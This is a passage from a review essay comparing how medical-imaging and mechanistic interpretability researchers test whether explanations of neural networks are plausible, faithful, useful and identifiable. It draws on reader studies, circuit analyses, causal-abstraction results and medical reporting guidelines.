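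This correlation is unsurprising, since Jin and colleagues had already found no significant difference in plausibility between these networks' correct and incorrect predictions. If a method cannot distinguish the two, making its heatmaps more plausible in general will make them more plausible for the mistakes. But it will do the same for the correct predictions, so the share of misleading explanations does not by itself show that doctors would be worse off.

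Whether doctors are misled depends on how they respond. In a study by the same group, 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone and then with a model's suggestion and a heatmap. They also scored from 0 to 10 how closely the heatmap matched their clinical judgement. The average score was 6.45 for the 649 final decisions that agreed with the model and 3.82 for the 95 that did not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how easy each scan was. However, surgeons who already agreed with the model may have scored its heatmap higher for that reason, so plausibility may not explain all of the difference.

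Jin and colleagues also prove a limit on what plausibility can do for a team of doctor and model. They assume that the doctor either accepts the model's answer or makes an independent decision. Let *a* be the model's accuracy and *h* the doctor's. If the doctor accepts a proportion *t* of the model's correct answers and *f* of its wrong ones, the team's accuracy is

*a*[*t* + (1 − *t*)*h*] + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)*h*.

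If plausibility is unrelated to correctness, the doctor accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so *t* = *f*. The formula then becomes *ta* + (1 − *t*)*h*, a weighted average of the two accuracies, which cannot exceed the better one. For example, if the model's accuracy *a* is 0.80, the doctor's accuracy *h* is 0.70 and the doctor accepts 90% of answers, the team's accuracy is 0.79, and the hospital would do better using the model alone. If the doctor still accepts 90% of the correct answers but only 40% of the wrong ones, the team's accuracy rises to 0.86, higher than either the model's or the doctor's alone.

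The proof depends on the doctor being able to rely only on plausibility. Real doctors often know which cases they find hard, and could accept the model's answer mainly in those. If the model finds different cases hard, the doctor and model together can therefore do better than either alone, even without an explanation.

Another of their arguments is weaker. They draw a causal diagram in which plausibility and faithfulness are both calculated from the explanation, and conclude that one cannot indicate the other because the two are independent once the explanation is known. But two examiners who mark the same essay separately are independent in this sense, and one examiner's mark is still a good guide to the other's. Plausibility would be a fair guide to faithfulness if every model relied on what experts rely on, but some models, the ones that most need checking, do not.

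### Usefulness and faulty models

Clinical researchers argue that an explanation fails if nobody can use it, however accurate it is. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, explainability is clinically actionable only when it helps people decide whether to accept, question or disregard the model's advice. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues call real users' performance on real tasks the gold standard for evaluating interpretability methods.

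This conflicts with Jacovi and Goldberg less than it seems to, because they accept that user performance matters for judging whether an explanation is useful. They object only to treating it as a measure of faithfulness. A hospital choosing software for its radiologists may reasonably care most about usefulness, while an engineer looking for the cause of a model's errors needs to know that the explanation is faithful.

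The clinical side also argues that disagreement with experts can expose a faulty model. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* says that clinicians need to know whether a model is focusing on the lesion or on irrelevant artefacts in the photograph. If a heatmap highlights a ruler beside a mole, a dermatologist can see that something is wrong, but cannot tell whether the model used the ruler or the heatmap incorrectly shows what the model used. The same review warns that heatmaps are often noisy and do not prove that a model is reliable.

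Expert judgement is therefore good evidence about a model once other tests have shown that the explanation is faithful, so the order of the tests matters. Lago and colleagues assess plausibility before fidelity, which can do harm mainly when the model is flawed. In the table below, two hypothetical methods explain two hypothetical pneumonia classifiers. The figures show how much each method's heatmaps overlap with the regions radiologists marked.

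| | Classifier that uses the diseased lung | Classifier that uses a hospital marker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful method | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Method that always highlights the lungs | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the developer requires an overlap of at least 0.40, both methods pass on the sound classifier, and a fidelity test can then identify the faithful one. On the flawed classifier, the faithful method has an overlap of only 0.05, so the developer discards it. The fidelity test then rejects the other method, which leaves the developer with no explanation and no warning about the marker. Testing fidelity first would keep the faithful method in both cases, and its low overlap on the flawed classifier would be a reason to investigate that classifier.

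That solution relies on good fidelity tests, but the results of deletion tests can depend on what replaces the deleted patches. A developer with an implausible heatmap will therefore sometimes have no firm way to tell whether the heatmap or the model is wrong.

### Overlap with expert markings

Overlap with expert markings measures plausibility, but researchers do not always call it that. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* calls it "correctness" and recommends comparing explanations with a ground truth, where one is available, as one would to measure a model's accuracy. Fayaz and colleagues correctly call it plausibility, and recommend that at least two radiologists validate it before anyone uses an explanation in high-stakes diagnosis. They report that Grad-CAM++ reached 73% overlap with radiologists' markings in studies of lung nodules, compared with 41%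 for standard Grad-CAM. These figures do not show which method more accurately reflects what the network did.

The best-known study of this kind is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), by Saporta, Gui and colleagues. They compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists' outlines of abnormalities. They also had a second group of radiologists outline the same abnormalities, because experts draw boundaries differently. Grad-CAM generally located the abnormalities better than the other methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the second group of radiologists.

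Saporta and colleagues measured plausibility, so either the heatmaps or the networks could have caused the gap between the heatmaps and the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on small abnormalities and those with complex shapes. Because Grad-CAM produces coarse maps, this pattern suggests that the method caused at least part of the gap.

Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026) describes a more recent study that measured both plausibility and faithfulness. Researchers applied four explanation methods to three networks that detect cancer in images of lymph-node tissue. Grad-CAM++ agreed best with 2,847 pathologists' annotations, with an overlap of 0.52. SHAP scored best on faithfulness, which the researchers measured by how much the output changed when they altered the highlighted regions. A developer who chose the most plausible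 method would therefore have missed the one that scored best on faithfulness. The article concludes that developers cannot have both properties in one tool, but four methods and one collection of images are too little evidence for that claim.

The same study found a correlation of 0.81 between a network's accuracy and how well its explanations agreed with the pathologists. Jin and colleagues similarly found that heatmaps were more plausible for their brain-tumour networks than for their less accurate knee networks. They compare an explanation method to a telescope, which should not be judged by what it is pointed at.

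Markings also depend on who makes them. Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians which features they had used to estimate a fetus's age from ultrasound images of its head, and the clinicians named a wide variety. If experts reach the same estimate from different features, a heatmap can match the features one expert used but not those another used.

In some experiments, overlap comes closer to measuring faithfulness. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) describes tests on brain scans from the UK Biobank, a collection with 45,760 usable participants. In one test, a network predicts the total amount of a common kind of white-matter lesion, and the researchers compare its heatmaps with software-drawn outlines of the lesions. The correct answer is calculated from the lesions themselves, so a network that predicts it accurately is likely to use them. This differs from asking radiologists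 which region they would have used for a diagnosis. But the network could still rely partly on something that tends to accompany the lesions, such as other signs of ageing, and only an intervention could rule that out.

Many researchers still judge explanations by looking at them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, a review of 32 studies, found four that had measured the quality of their explanations. The other 28 mostly relied on visual inspection or comparison with experts or known anatomy, or reported no separate evaluation.

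### Reader studies

Reader studies measure usefulness by comparing doctors' decisions with and without help. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, tested whether explanations protect doctors from a biased model. In this randomised *JAMA* study, 457 hospital clinicians in the United States diagnosed patients from written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the models they saw were deliberately biased, including one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

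| Help from the model | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 |

Biased models lowered doctors' accuracy by 11 points, and adding heatmaps recovered only about 2 of them, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is evidence against expecting doctors to notice a model's faults from its heatmaps, but not evidence that the heatmaps were unfaithful. A heatmap only highlights places on an X-ray, so it cannot show that the model is reacting to the patient's age.

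*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports a more favourable result. In the study, 125 participants from ten countries reviewed 50 head CT scans for brain bleeds three times: without AI, with a prediction alone, and with a prediction and annotations on the scan. Participants lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. Annotations made them less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, especially on difficult scans that showed a bleed.

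Yesil Science's *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (2026) gives figures from the version in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The AI's advice was right in 80% of cases. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84, which would raise a doctor's accuracy from 75% to about 85%. But this compares annotated advice with no AI at all, so part of the gain comes from the prediction. It also leaves out the cases in which the advice was wrong. An accurate circle around a bleed would help a doctor find it even if the model had not used that region to make its prediction.

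Mammography supplies a real counterpart to Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations and Grad-CAM heatmaps. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category on a scale of suspicion. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports how often the radiologists followed these altered recommendations:

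| When the radiologist saw the recommendation | Without a heatmap | With a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before making a decision | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| After making a correct decision | 33.9% | 17.2% |

The heatmaps apparently halved the errors, but they cannot have been faithful explanations of the altered recommendations, because the network had not produced those recommendations. Perhaps the heatmaps helped because they fitted the network's original output and seemed wrong beside the altered one, or because they made the radiologists look again.

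Practice may also explain some of the improvement. The radiologists went through the three conditions in the same order, at least a month apart, so they had already seen every mammogram twice when they got the heatmaps. The study had only six radiologists from one centre, half of the mammograms were malignant, and there were far more errors than a working system would make. It therefore shows a possible effect, but not how large that effect would be in a clinic.

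### One explanation and many readers

An explanation's usefulness depends on who reads it, although its faithfulness does not. Nicolson and colleagues' study shows how much usefulness can vary between readers. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated gestational age from 65 ultrasound images in each of three stages. A model also estimated the age, by comparing parts of each image with parts of its training images, and its explanations showed the most important comparisons.

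The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimates and 14.3 days with the explanations as well. The improvement from adding explanations was not statistically significant, and the model's own error was 9.4 days. Six clinicians did better with the explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four did worse, by up to 4.6. All ten had explanations from the same model, so differences in faithfulness cannot account for the variation between clinicians.

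Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit from the explanations. Those who said afterwards that they had helped tended to be those who had improved. One clinician whose error grew by 4.4 days wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". The objection to the explanations may have been fair, but rejecting the model's estimates too was a mistake, because the model was usually more accurate.

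The type of reader mattered in a larger study of skin disease, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. They report that experienced physicians benefited from the AI's help whether or not the AI was correct. Both groups did worse when they saw a wrong suggestion before forming their own opinion.

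HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes the version that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Every type of explanation made the public more accurate, largely because people deferred to the AI. Explanations written by a language model increased the public's confidence even when the AI was wrong, and people often found vague or generic reasons more convincing. This directly supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about ratings, because a vague reason can get a better rating while giving the reader less information about the model.

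The physicians did best with the prediction alone. Participants in Gaube and colleagues' study did better with annotations, but the tasks differed. A small bleed can be hard to find in a head scan, so an annotation that locates it supplies part of the answer. In a photograph of a rash, the physician can already see where the problem is.

Other studies of written explanations also found that an explanation's form matters. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 healthcare practitioners judged chest X-rays with written explanations, heatmaps or both. Written explanations led them to rely too much on the AI, and adding heatmaps reduced this. The researchers accounted for whether each explanation was factually correct, but this is different from whether it was faithful. "There is fluid at the base of the left lung" can be true of an X-ray even if the fluid played no part in the model's prediction.

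Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied how explanations from language models affect radiologists' diagnoses. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning, while a list of possible diagnoses, a format they knew well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Showing whether the written steps matched the model's computation would take a different experiment.

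How useful doctors find AI help can also differ from how much it improves their performance. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* tested AI help for recognising genetic conditions from photographs of faces. Participants found the help useful, especially when it agreed with their own reasoning, but it had little effect on how often they were right.

Some studies find a clear benefit. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone, and the gain did not detectably vary with experience. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that 23 of the 34 studies that measured decision-making reported a positive effect. Only six studies measured safety, and two of those reported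 a negative effect. Little of this evidence therefore concerns what happens when explanations go wrong.

An explanation may not be the best tool for helping doctors decide when to rely on a model. *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations* (Cabitza and Parimbelli, 2026) proposes showing them well-calibrated confidence scores, warnings that a case is unlike the training data, and relevant past cases. Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation heatmap was useful because it worked as a confidence score, although it was presented as an explanation. A plain confidence score would be just as useful without giving users a false account of the model.

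### Metrics and clinical relevance

Reader studies are slow and expensive, so researchers would like to replace them with a score that a computer can calculate. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026), published in *Medical Image Analysis*, tested seven such metrics on eight heatmap methods, using large collections of brain MRI scans. It compared the metrics with three measures of clinical relevance. Two came from statistical studies of brain anatomy, one for small points in the scan and the other for whole regions. The third was the judgement of expert radiologists.

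Many widely used metrics had almost no correlation with these measures. Several also varied more with the type of network than with the quality of the explanation method. Only Robustness, which measures how similar a method's heatmaps remain when researchers retrain the network from different random starting weights, did well throughout. The study recommends it as a scalable substitute for clinical validation.

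All three measures of clinical relevance describe what matters in the brain or to a radiologist, so the study validated the metrics against plausibility. If the network relies on something else, a low correlation between a faithfulness metric and these measures would be a correct result. It is also not always a fault if a score varies with the type of network, because Jacovi and Goldberg expected the same method to be more faithful to some models than to others.

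A method can score perfectly on robustness, as on Lago and colleagues' consistency criterion, and still reveal nothing about the network. Faithful heatmaps can also score badly, because two networks that learn different strategies for the same task, as Blake and colleagues' oesophagus networks apparently did, should produce different heatmaps.

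## Whether a passed test identifies the mechanism

When a heatmap passes a test, clinical researchers usually conclude that some feature of the image influenced the output, as DeGrave and colleagues did about laterality markers. Mechanistic researchers often conclude that they have found the algorithm a network uses, as Wang and colleagues did for indirect object identification. This claim is stronger because it implies that the network is not using some other algorithm that would have passed the same tests.

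Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if ideal data would leave only one possible value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation identifiable if no other explanation meets the researchers' criteria. They call two explanations of the same behaviour incompatible if the explanations name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

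### Counting the explanations that pass

Méloux and colleagues trained a network small enough that they could test nearly every possible explanation of its behaviour. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and it computed "A or B, but not both".

They first listed every possible circuit, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and kept the 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then looked for logic gates that matched the activations of each circuit's neurons, and found an average of 536 complete interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

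A single neuron can have several interpretations because someone has to decide which activations count as "true". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when inputs A and B are both false, 0.5 when one is true and 0.9 when both are true. With a cut-off of 0.3, the neuron computes "A or B". With a cut-off of 0.7, it computes "A and B". Both descriptions leave out that the neuron adds up its inputs. Some of the 45,543 interpretations may therefore be different simplifications of the same activations rather than rival accounts of what the network does.

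They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that behaved like its variables when they swapped activations between inputs. They tested two of the 56 algorithms of the permitted form that compute this function. Both algorithms had an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and together the two fitted the network in 159 different ways. Swaps can distinguish two procedures for this function in a network with only two units, but six hidden neurons offer many more places to put each variable.

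Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for an algorithm from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

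These tests were easy to pass because a function of two true-or-false inputs has only four cases, and a wrong explanation can fit four cases far more easily than it could fit thousands of sentences. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that the problem might disappear in large language models, but argue that someone would have to show why.

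### Why the smallest circuit can be wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example simple enough to check by hand. A network copies its input *X*, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Researchers test a circuit by setting every unit outside it to 0.

| | Matches the network under ablation | Output when *X* = 0 and A is set to 1 | Output when *X* = 0 and B is set to 1 |
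|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | Always | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | Always | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | Always | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful under ablation. A researcher who prefers the smallest one would reject the only circuit that describes the whole network, and would still have no reason to choose A over B. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's explanatory virtues do not provide a reason either, since the two smaller circuits, A and B, are equally simple and accurate.

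Setting one unit to 1 while the input is 0 distinguishes the circuits. Adding an intervention to a test can only reduce the number of explanations that pass perfectly. But Méloux and colleagues point out that they knew in advance which interventions would separate the two paths. In a large network, a backup path may become active only on certain inputs, and the problem of finding the right interventions is unsolved.

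### Competing circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can test every part of a small group of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In most cases, the model then preferred the first step's answer ("Simba" in this example) to the final answer ("Scar"). Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

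Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons. A few neurons were often enough to change the model's answer, and sometimes two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. Among the questions whose answer the full group changed, two such subsets existed for 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama 3.2 1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma 3 1B. This was more common when the model only slightly preferred the right answer.

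The neurons' effects roughly added up, so the subsets are not necessarily rival mechanisms. A better description might be that many neurons each shift the answer slightly, and any large enough group of them can change it. Presenting one such group as the mechanism would be a mistake.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether researchers who make different but reasonable choices would reach the same conclusion. Mahale searched for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small using thousands of combinations of published settings, including different types of ablation and different scores. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Among the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit, two chosen at random gave different statements 73% of the time. About 48% of these combinations placed the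 circuit mainly in the early layers and 44% in the late ones.

Part of this disagreement is over the size of the circuit, which researchers partly choose. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and considered only their location, 27% of pairs disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same sizes. The searches therefore agreed more often than chance, but not reliably enough to settle where the mechanism is.

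The settings also don't all test the same thing, because the type of ablation partly determines what a circuit has to do, so two researchers who disagree may both be right about what they measured. But fixing any one setting did not remove the disagreement. Even when every search used the same score, 59% of pairs gave different statements.

Changing the size of a circuit's parts may not help. Li and Subramani found faults both in circuits of large components and in circuits of single neurons, and they report preliminary evidence that circuits made of features do not solve these problems.

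### Maps that do the algorithm's work

To swap an algorithm's variables between inputs, researchers need a map from the network's activations to those variables. The simplest maps assign each variable to particular neurons. Linear maps can also assign a variable to a weighted sum of many neurons. Researchers commonly assume that networks store information linearly, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require it.

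*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if any map is allowed, any algorithm for a task can match any network that performs it. The proof assumes some technical conditions, and also that a layer's activations differ for every input and that every possible answer has some activations that produce it.

The first assumption means that the activations retain all the information in the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can use them to compute the algorithm's output after a swap. The second assumption means that the map can also find activations that make the network produce that output. Every swap therefore succeeds, but only because the map itself computes what the algorithm would output.

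The researchers also trained such maps, using an algorithm for the indirect-object task with one variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With a small neural network as the map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On a model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to 100% only after the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance.

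This seems to favour linear maps, and the researchers are inclined to agree, though they say they cannot justify the preference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. They may also miss a variable that the network stores in another form, but unrestricted maps can find a variable that is not there.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small networks that store variables non-linearly, but says nobody had found an example in a pretrained large language model. Such examples may be rare, which would make linear maps a reasonable choice for language models. But researchers have mostly searched with linear methods, which would tend to miss non-linear storage.

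Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. Nothing later in the network uses this neuron. A separate activation records whether the subject is singular or plural and determines whether the model writes "is" or "are".

Suppose, with invented values, that a researcher uses the sum and the difference of these two activations as variables:

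| Sentence | Gender neuron | Number activation | Sum | Difference | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man next to the counter | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | is |
| The woman next to the counter | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | is |
| The man, with the woman's sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | are |

Copying the second sentence's sum into the first, while keeping the first sentence's difference, changes the number activation from −1 to 1. The model then writes "are", as if the subject's gender determined the verb. The gender neuron affects nothing in the model itself, so the apparent link between gender and the verb comes from the map.

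Swapping the sum between two sentences about women would easily expose this example, because the verb would stay "is" although the supposed rule requires "are". But Sutter and colleagues also found parasite features of this kind when they searched with linear maps in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful.

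### Explanations of untrained networks

In a neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the pictures. Méloux and colleagues collect similar results from interpretability research, with random-weight networks that have learned nothing in place of the dead salmon.

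Adebayo and colleagues showed that heatmaps can look convincing on networks with random weights. The features of sparse autoencoders can too, as can the results of causal abstraction, which the random language models above demonstrate. Probes have the same problem. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict something, such as whether a film review is positive, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it and may have done nothing to produce it. For example, the word "terrible" still leaves a distinctive trace after passing through random layers, and a probe can learn to recognise it.

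Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers first state which questions the explanation should answer about the network, which explanations they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The error of an explanation *e* is then

*L*(*e*) = E[*D*(*q*, *S*<sub>e</sub>(*q*))],

where *q* is the network's answer to a question, *S*<sub>e</sub>(*q*) is the answer that the explanation predicts, *D* is the difference between them, and E is the average over the chosen questions. If the questions are swaps and *D* is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − *L*.

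If several explanations have the same lowest error, the researchers should report all of them rather than pick one. They should also compare the score with a null, meaning the scores that the same method gets when the mechanism they hope to find is absent. One null is a set of *B* copies of the network with random weights. If *k* of these copies score at least as well as the trained network, then

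*p* = (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1).

A small *p* means that random networks rarely score so well. In an invented example, a probe on a trained network classifies 80% of film reviews correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Probes trained on 20 random copies of the network average 78%, and six of them reach 80% or more, so *p* = 7/21, or 0.33. The network's training therefore accounts for only about 2 of the 30 percentage points above guessing. If the trained network had scored 90% and no random copy had matched it, *p* would have been 1/21, or just under 0.05.

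Méloux and colleagues tested probes for sentiment on BERT, a language model from 2018, and compared the results with those from 100 randomised copies of the model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. On another model, Pythia-160M, they trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's representations of the words before the first layer already explained about 45% of the variation. This fell to about 38% after random layers, while the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. The comparison therefore weakened the claim that language models represent geography, but did not rule it out.

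The result depends on the choice of null. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The comparison with random neurons showed that the model needed these 12, but it could not have shown whether they carried information about any particular city, and the replacement test found no evidence that they did.

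A good null can show that a score is unlikely to come from a random network, but it does not make the explanation identifiable. A trained network may still have many explanations with equally good scores, as the logic-gate networks did.

### Narrower claims and further tests

One response is to claim only that an intervention had a particular effect. Méloux and colleagues note that the effect of a specific intervention on a specific network is identifiable, because the researchers control both. It remains uncertain whether the mechanism is located in the component they changed. Clinical researchers such as Innani and colleagues already tend to make the narrower claim. Some mechanistic researchers are similarly cautious. For example, Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples that a model may handle differently and finding a circuit for each group, but they treat the groups as hypotheses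 to test, not as established mechanisms.

Clinical researchers can still claim too much about the disease. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) consider researchers in medicine and many other fields who explain an accurate model to learn about the world. Accuracy shows that the model's predictions match real outcomes, and faithfulness shows that the explanation matches the model, but neither shows that the model reaches its predictions in the same way that nature produces the outcomes.

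A network might predict a disease perfectly from a harmless feature that always accompanies it, and a perfectly faithful explanation would highlight that feature. Oh and Jin argue that such an explanation can suggest how a disease might work, provided that existing theory or other evidence makes the suggestion worth pursuing. Confirming the suggestion requires evidence from outside the model, such as an experiment on the disease. A more detailed explanation, such as a circuit, would not be enough, because it adds information only about the network.

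Another response is to accept approximate explanations. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares them to scientific models, which simplify the world but can still teach us about it if we know where they depart from it. Both fields already measure faithfulness by degrees. Accepting approximation answers the complaint that no explanation is perfect, but it doesn't solve identifiability. Two incompatible algorithms can both score 90%, and the score does not show which, if either, is the better approximation.

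Testing predictions on new inputs is more effective against an explanation that fits its examples too closely. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, where the map's accuracy was low. The paper proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Flexible maps did generalise to unseen sentences when the names were familiar, so new inputs help only if they differ from the examples in a way that matters to the explanation.

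Mechanistic researchers already test explanations by using them to predict when a model will fail. Wang and colleagues, for example, predicted that repeating the correct name would cause errors. Clinical researchers routinely test their models on patients from other hospitals, which shows whether a model's accuracy carries over but not whether the explanation does. They could test the explanation by using it to predict which of the new patients the model will misdiagnose.

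Finally, researchers can judge an explanation by whether it helps with a practical task. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over a method that searches for variables in a network's activations. Critics showed that its interventions could work by activating paths that the network does not normally use. The method's defenders replied, among other things, that its explanations still let researchers predict and control the network. If control is the goal, several incompatible explanations may be equally good. But an engineer who wants to know whether a model will behave the same way in a new setting needs to know which paths it normally uses.

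In medicine, the practical task is usually diagnosis, and reader studies already measure whether explanations help doctors diagnose patients. An unfaithful explanation can pass that test. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) suggests that post-hoc explanations are better suited to work such as drug discovery, where scientists can check the resulting hypothesis in the laboratory. If an explanation highlights part of a genetic sequence, an experiment can show whether that part matters in a living cell. A positive result would confirm the hypothesis about the cell even if the explanation had misrepresented the model.

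## How each field publishes and reports results

Readers can judge a claim of faithfulness only if the researchers report how they tested it, and reporting requirements depend on where they publish. Clinical papers mostly appear in medical and imaging journals. Mechanistic results usually appear first as preprints, conference papers, forum posts or company web pages. Some work is published both ways, including Lago and colleagues' framework, which circulated as a preprint before a journal published it.

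### Medical journals

The editor of a medical journal sends a submitted paper to outside reviewers, often clinicians or imaging researchers, and may then reject it or ask for changes. Researchers who use patients' scans or records need an ethics committee to approve the study or confirm that it is exempt.

Leading medical journals also refuse to publish a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling the first participant. Registration commits them to a main outcome. Without it, they could measure ten outcomes and present whichever came out well. If a treatment does nothing and each of ten independent outcomes has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. The rule does not apply to studies that only make heatmaps from old scans, because they are not trials. Some researchers register other kinds of work voluntarily.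 For example, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* registered its review protocol before the literature search.

Peer review can change a paper substantially. The first literature search for *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026) covered studies up to 2023. After peer review, the research team extended the search by a year, and 200 of the 371 studies in the published version are from 2024. The reviewers missed an error in the abstract, however. According to the abstract, 163 of the 371 studies, or 53.4%, used visual explanations, but 163 is only 44% of 371. It is 53.4% of the 305 studies that used post-hoc methods.

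Journal review can be quick. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a guide for radiologists by Durak, Bagci and colleagues, was accepted 20 days after the journal received it. Three of its authors are section editors at the journal but declare that they had no part in the review.

### Reporting guidelines for medical AI

A reporting guideline is a checklist of what a paper should describe, and many medical journals ask authors to submit a completed copy. Four such guidelines cover most research on medical AI.

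| Guideline | Studies it covers | What it asks about explanations |
|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials of AI | No item on explanation methods. Authors describe the AI's output and how it contributed to decisions. |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early, small-scale use of AI decision support in clinics | No item on faithfulness. Authors describe how the output was presented to users, and report on usability. |
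| CLAIM (2020, updated 2024) | AI in medical imaging | Authors describe any explanation method, such as heatmaps, and how they validated it. |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Models that predict a diagnosis or outcome | No item on explanation methods. Authors specify the model and state whether its code is available. |

If a randomised trial gives doctors a heatmap with every diagnosis, CONSORT-AI requires the researchers to describe the heatmaps as part of the output and explain how doctors used them. They could comply without reporting whether the heatmaps reflected what the network did.

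Only CLAIM calls for that information, and it lets authors decide what counts as validation. Comparing an explanation with radiologists' outlines would probably satisfy a reviewer, although this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

In *Explainable Medical Imaging AI Needs Human-Centered Design*, Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2021) proposed INTRPRT, a further guideline for people designing explanations. It grades the evidence that an explanation suits its users. At level 0, nobody has investigated the users. The evidence is a one-off survey or similar at level 1, published material such as a clinical guideline at level 2, and repeated user feedback during development at level 3. A developer could reach level 3 with an unfaithful heatmap, since the levels concern whether an explanation suits its users.

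Durak and colleagues say that the field has no universally accepted standard for the quality of an explanation. As a result, a hospital may have no way to compare two products that both advertise explainable outputs. Durak and colleagues expect standard evaluation frameworks to emerge, similar to the existing reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy.

### The proposed scorecard

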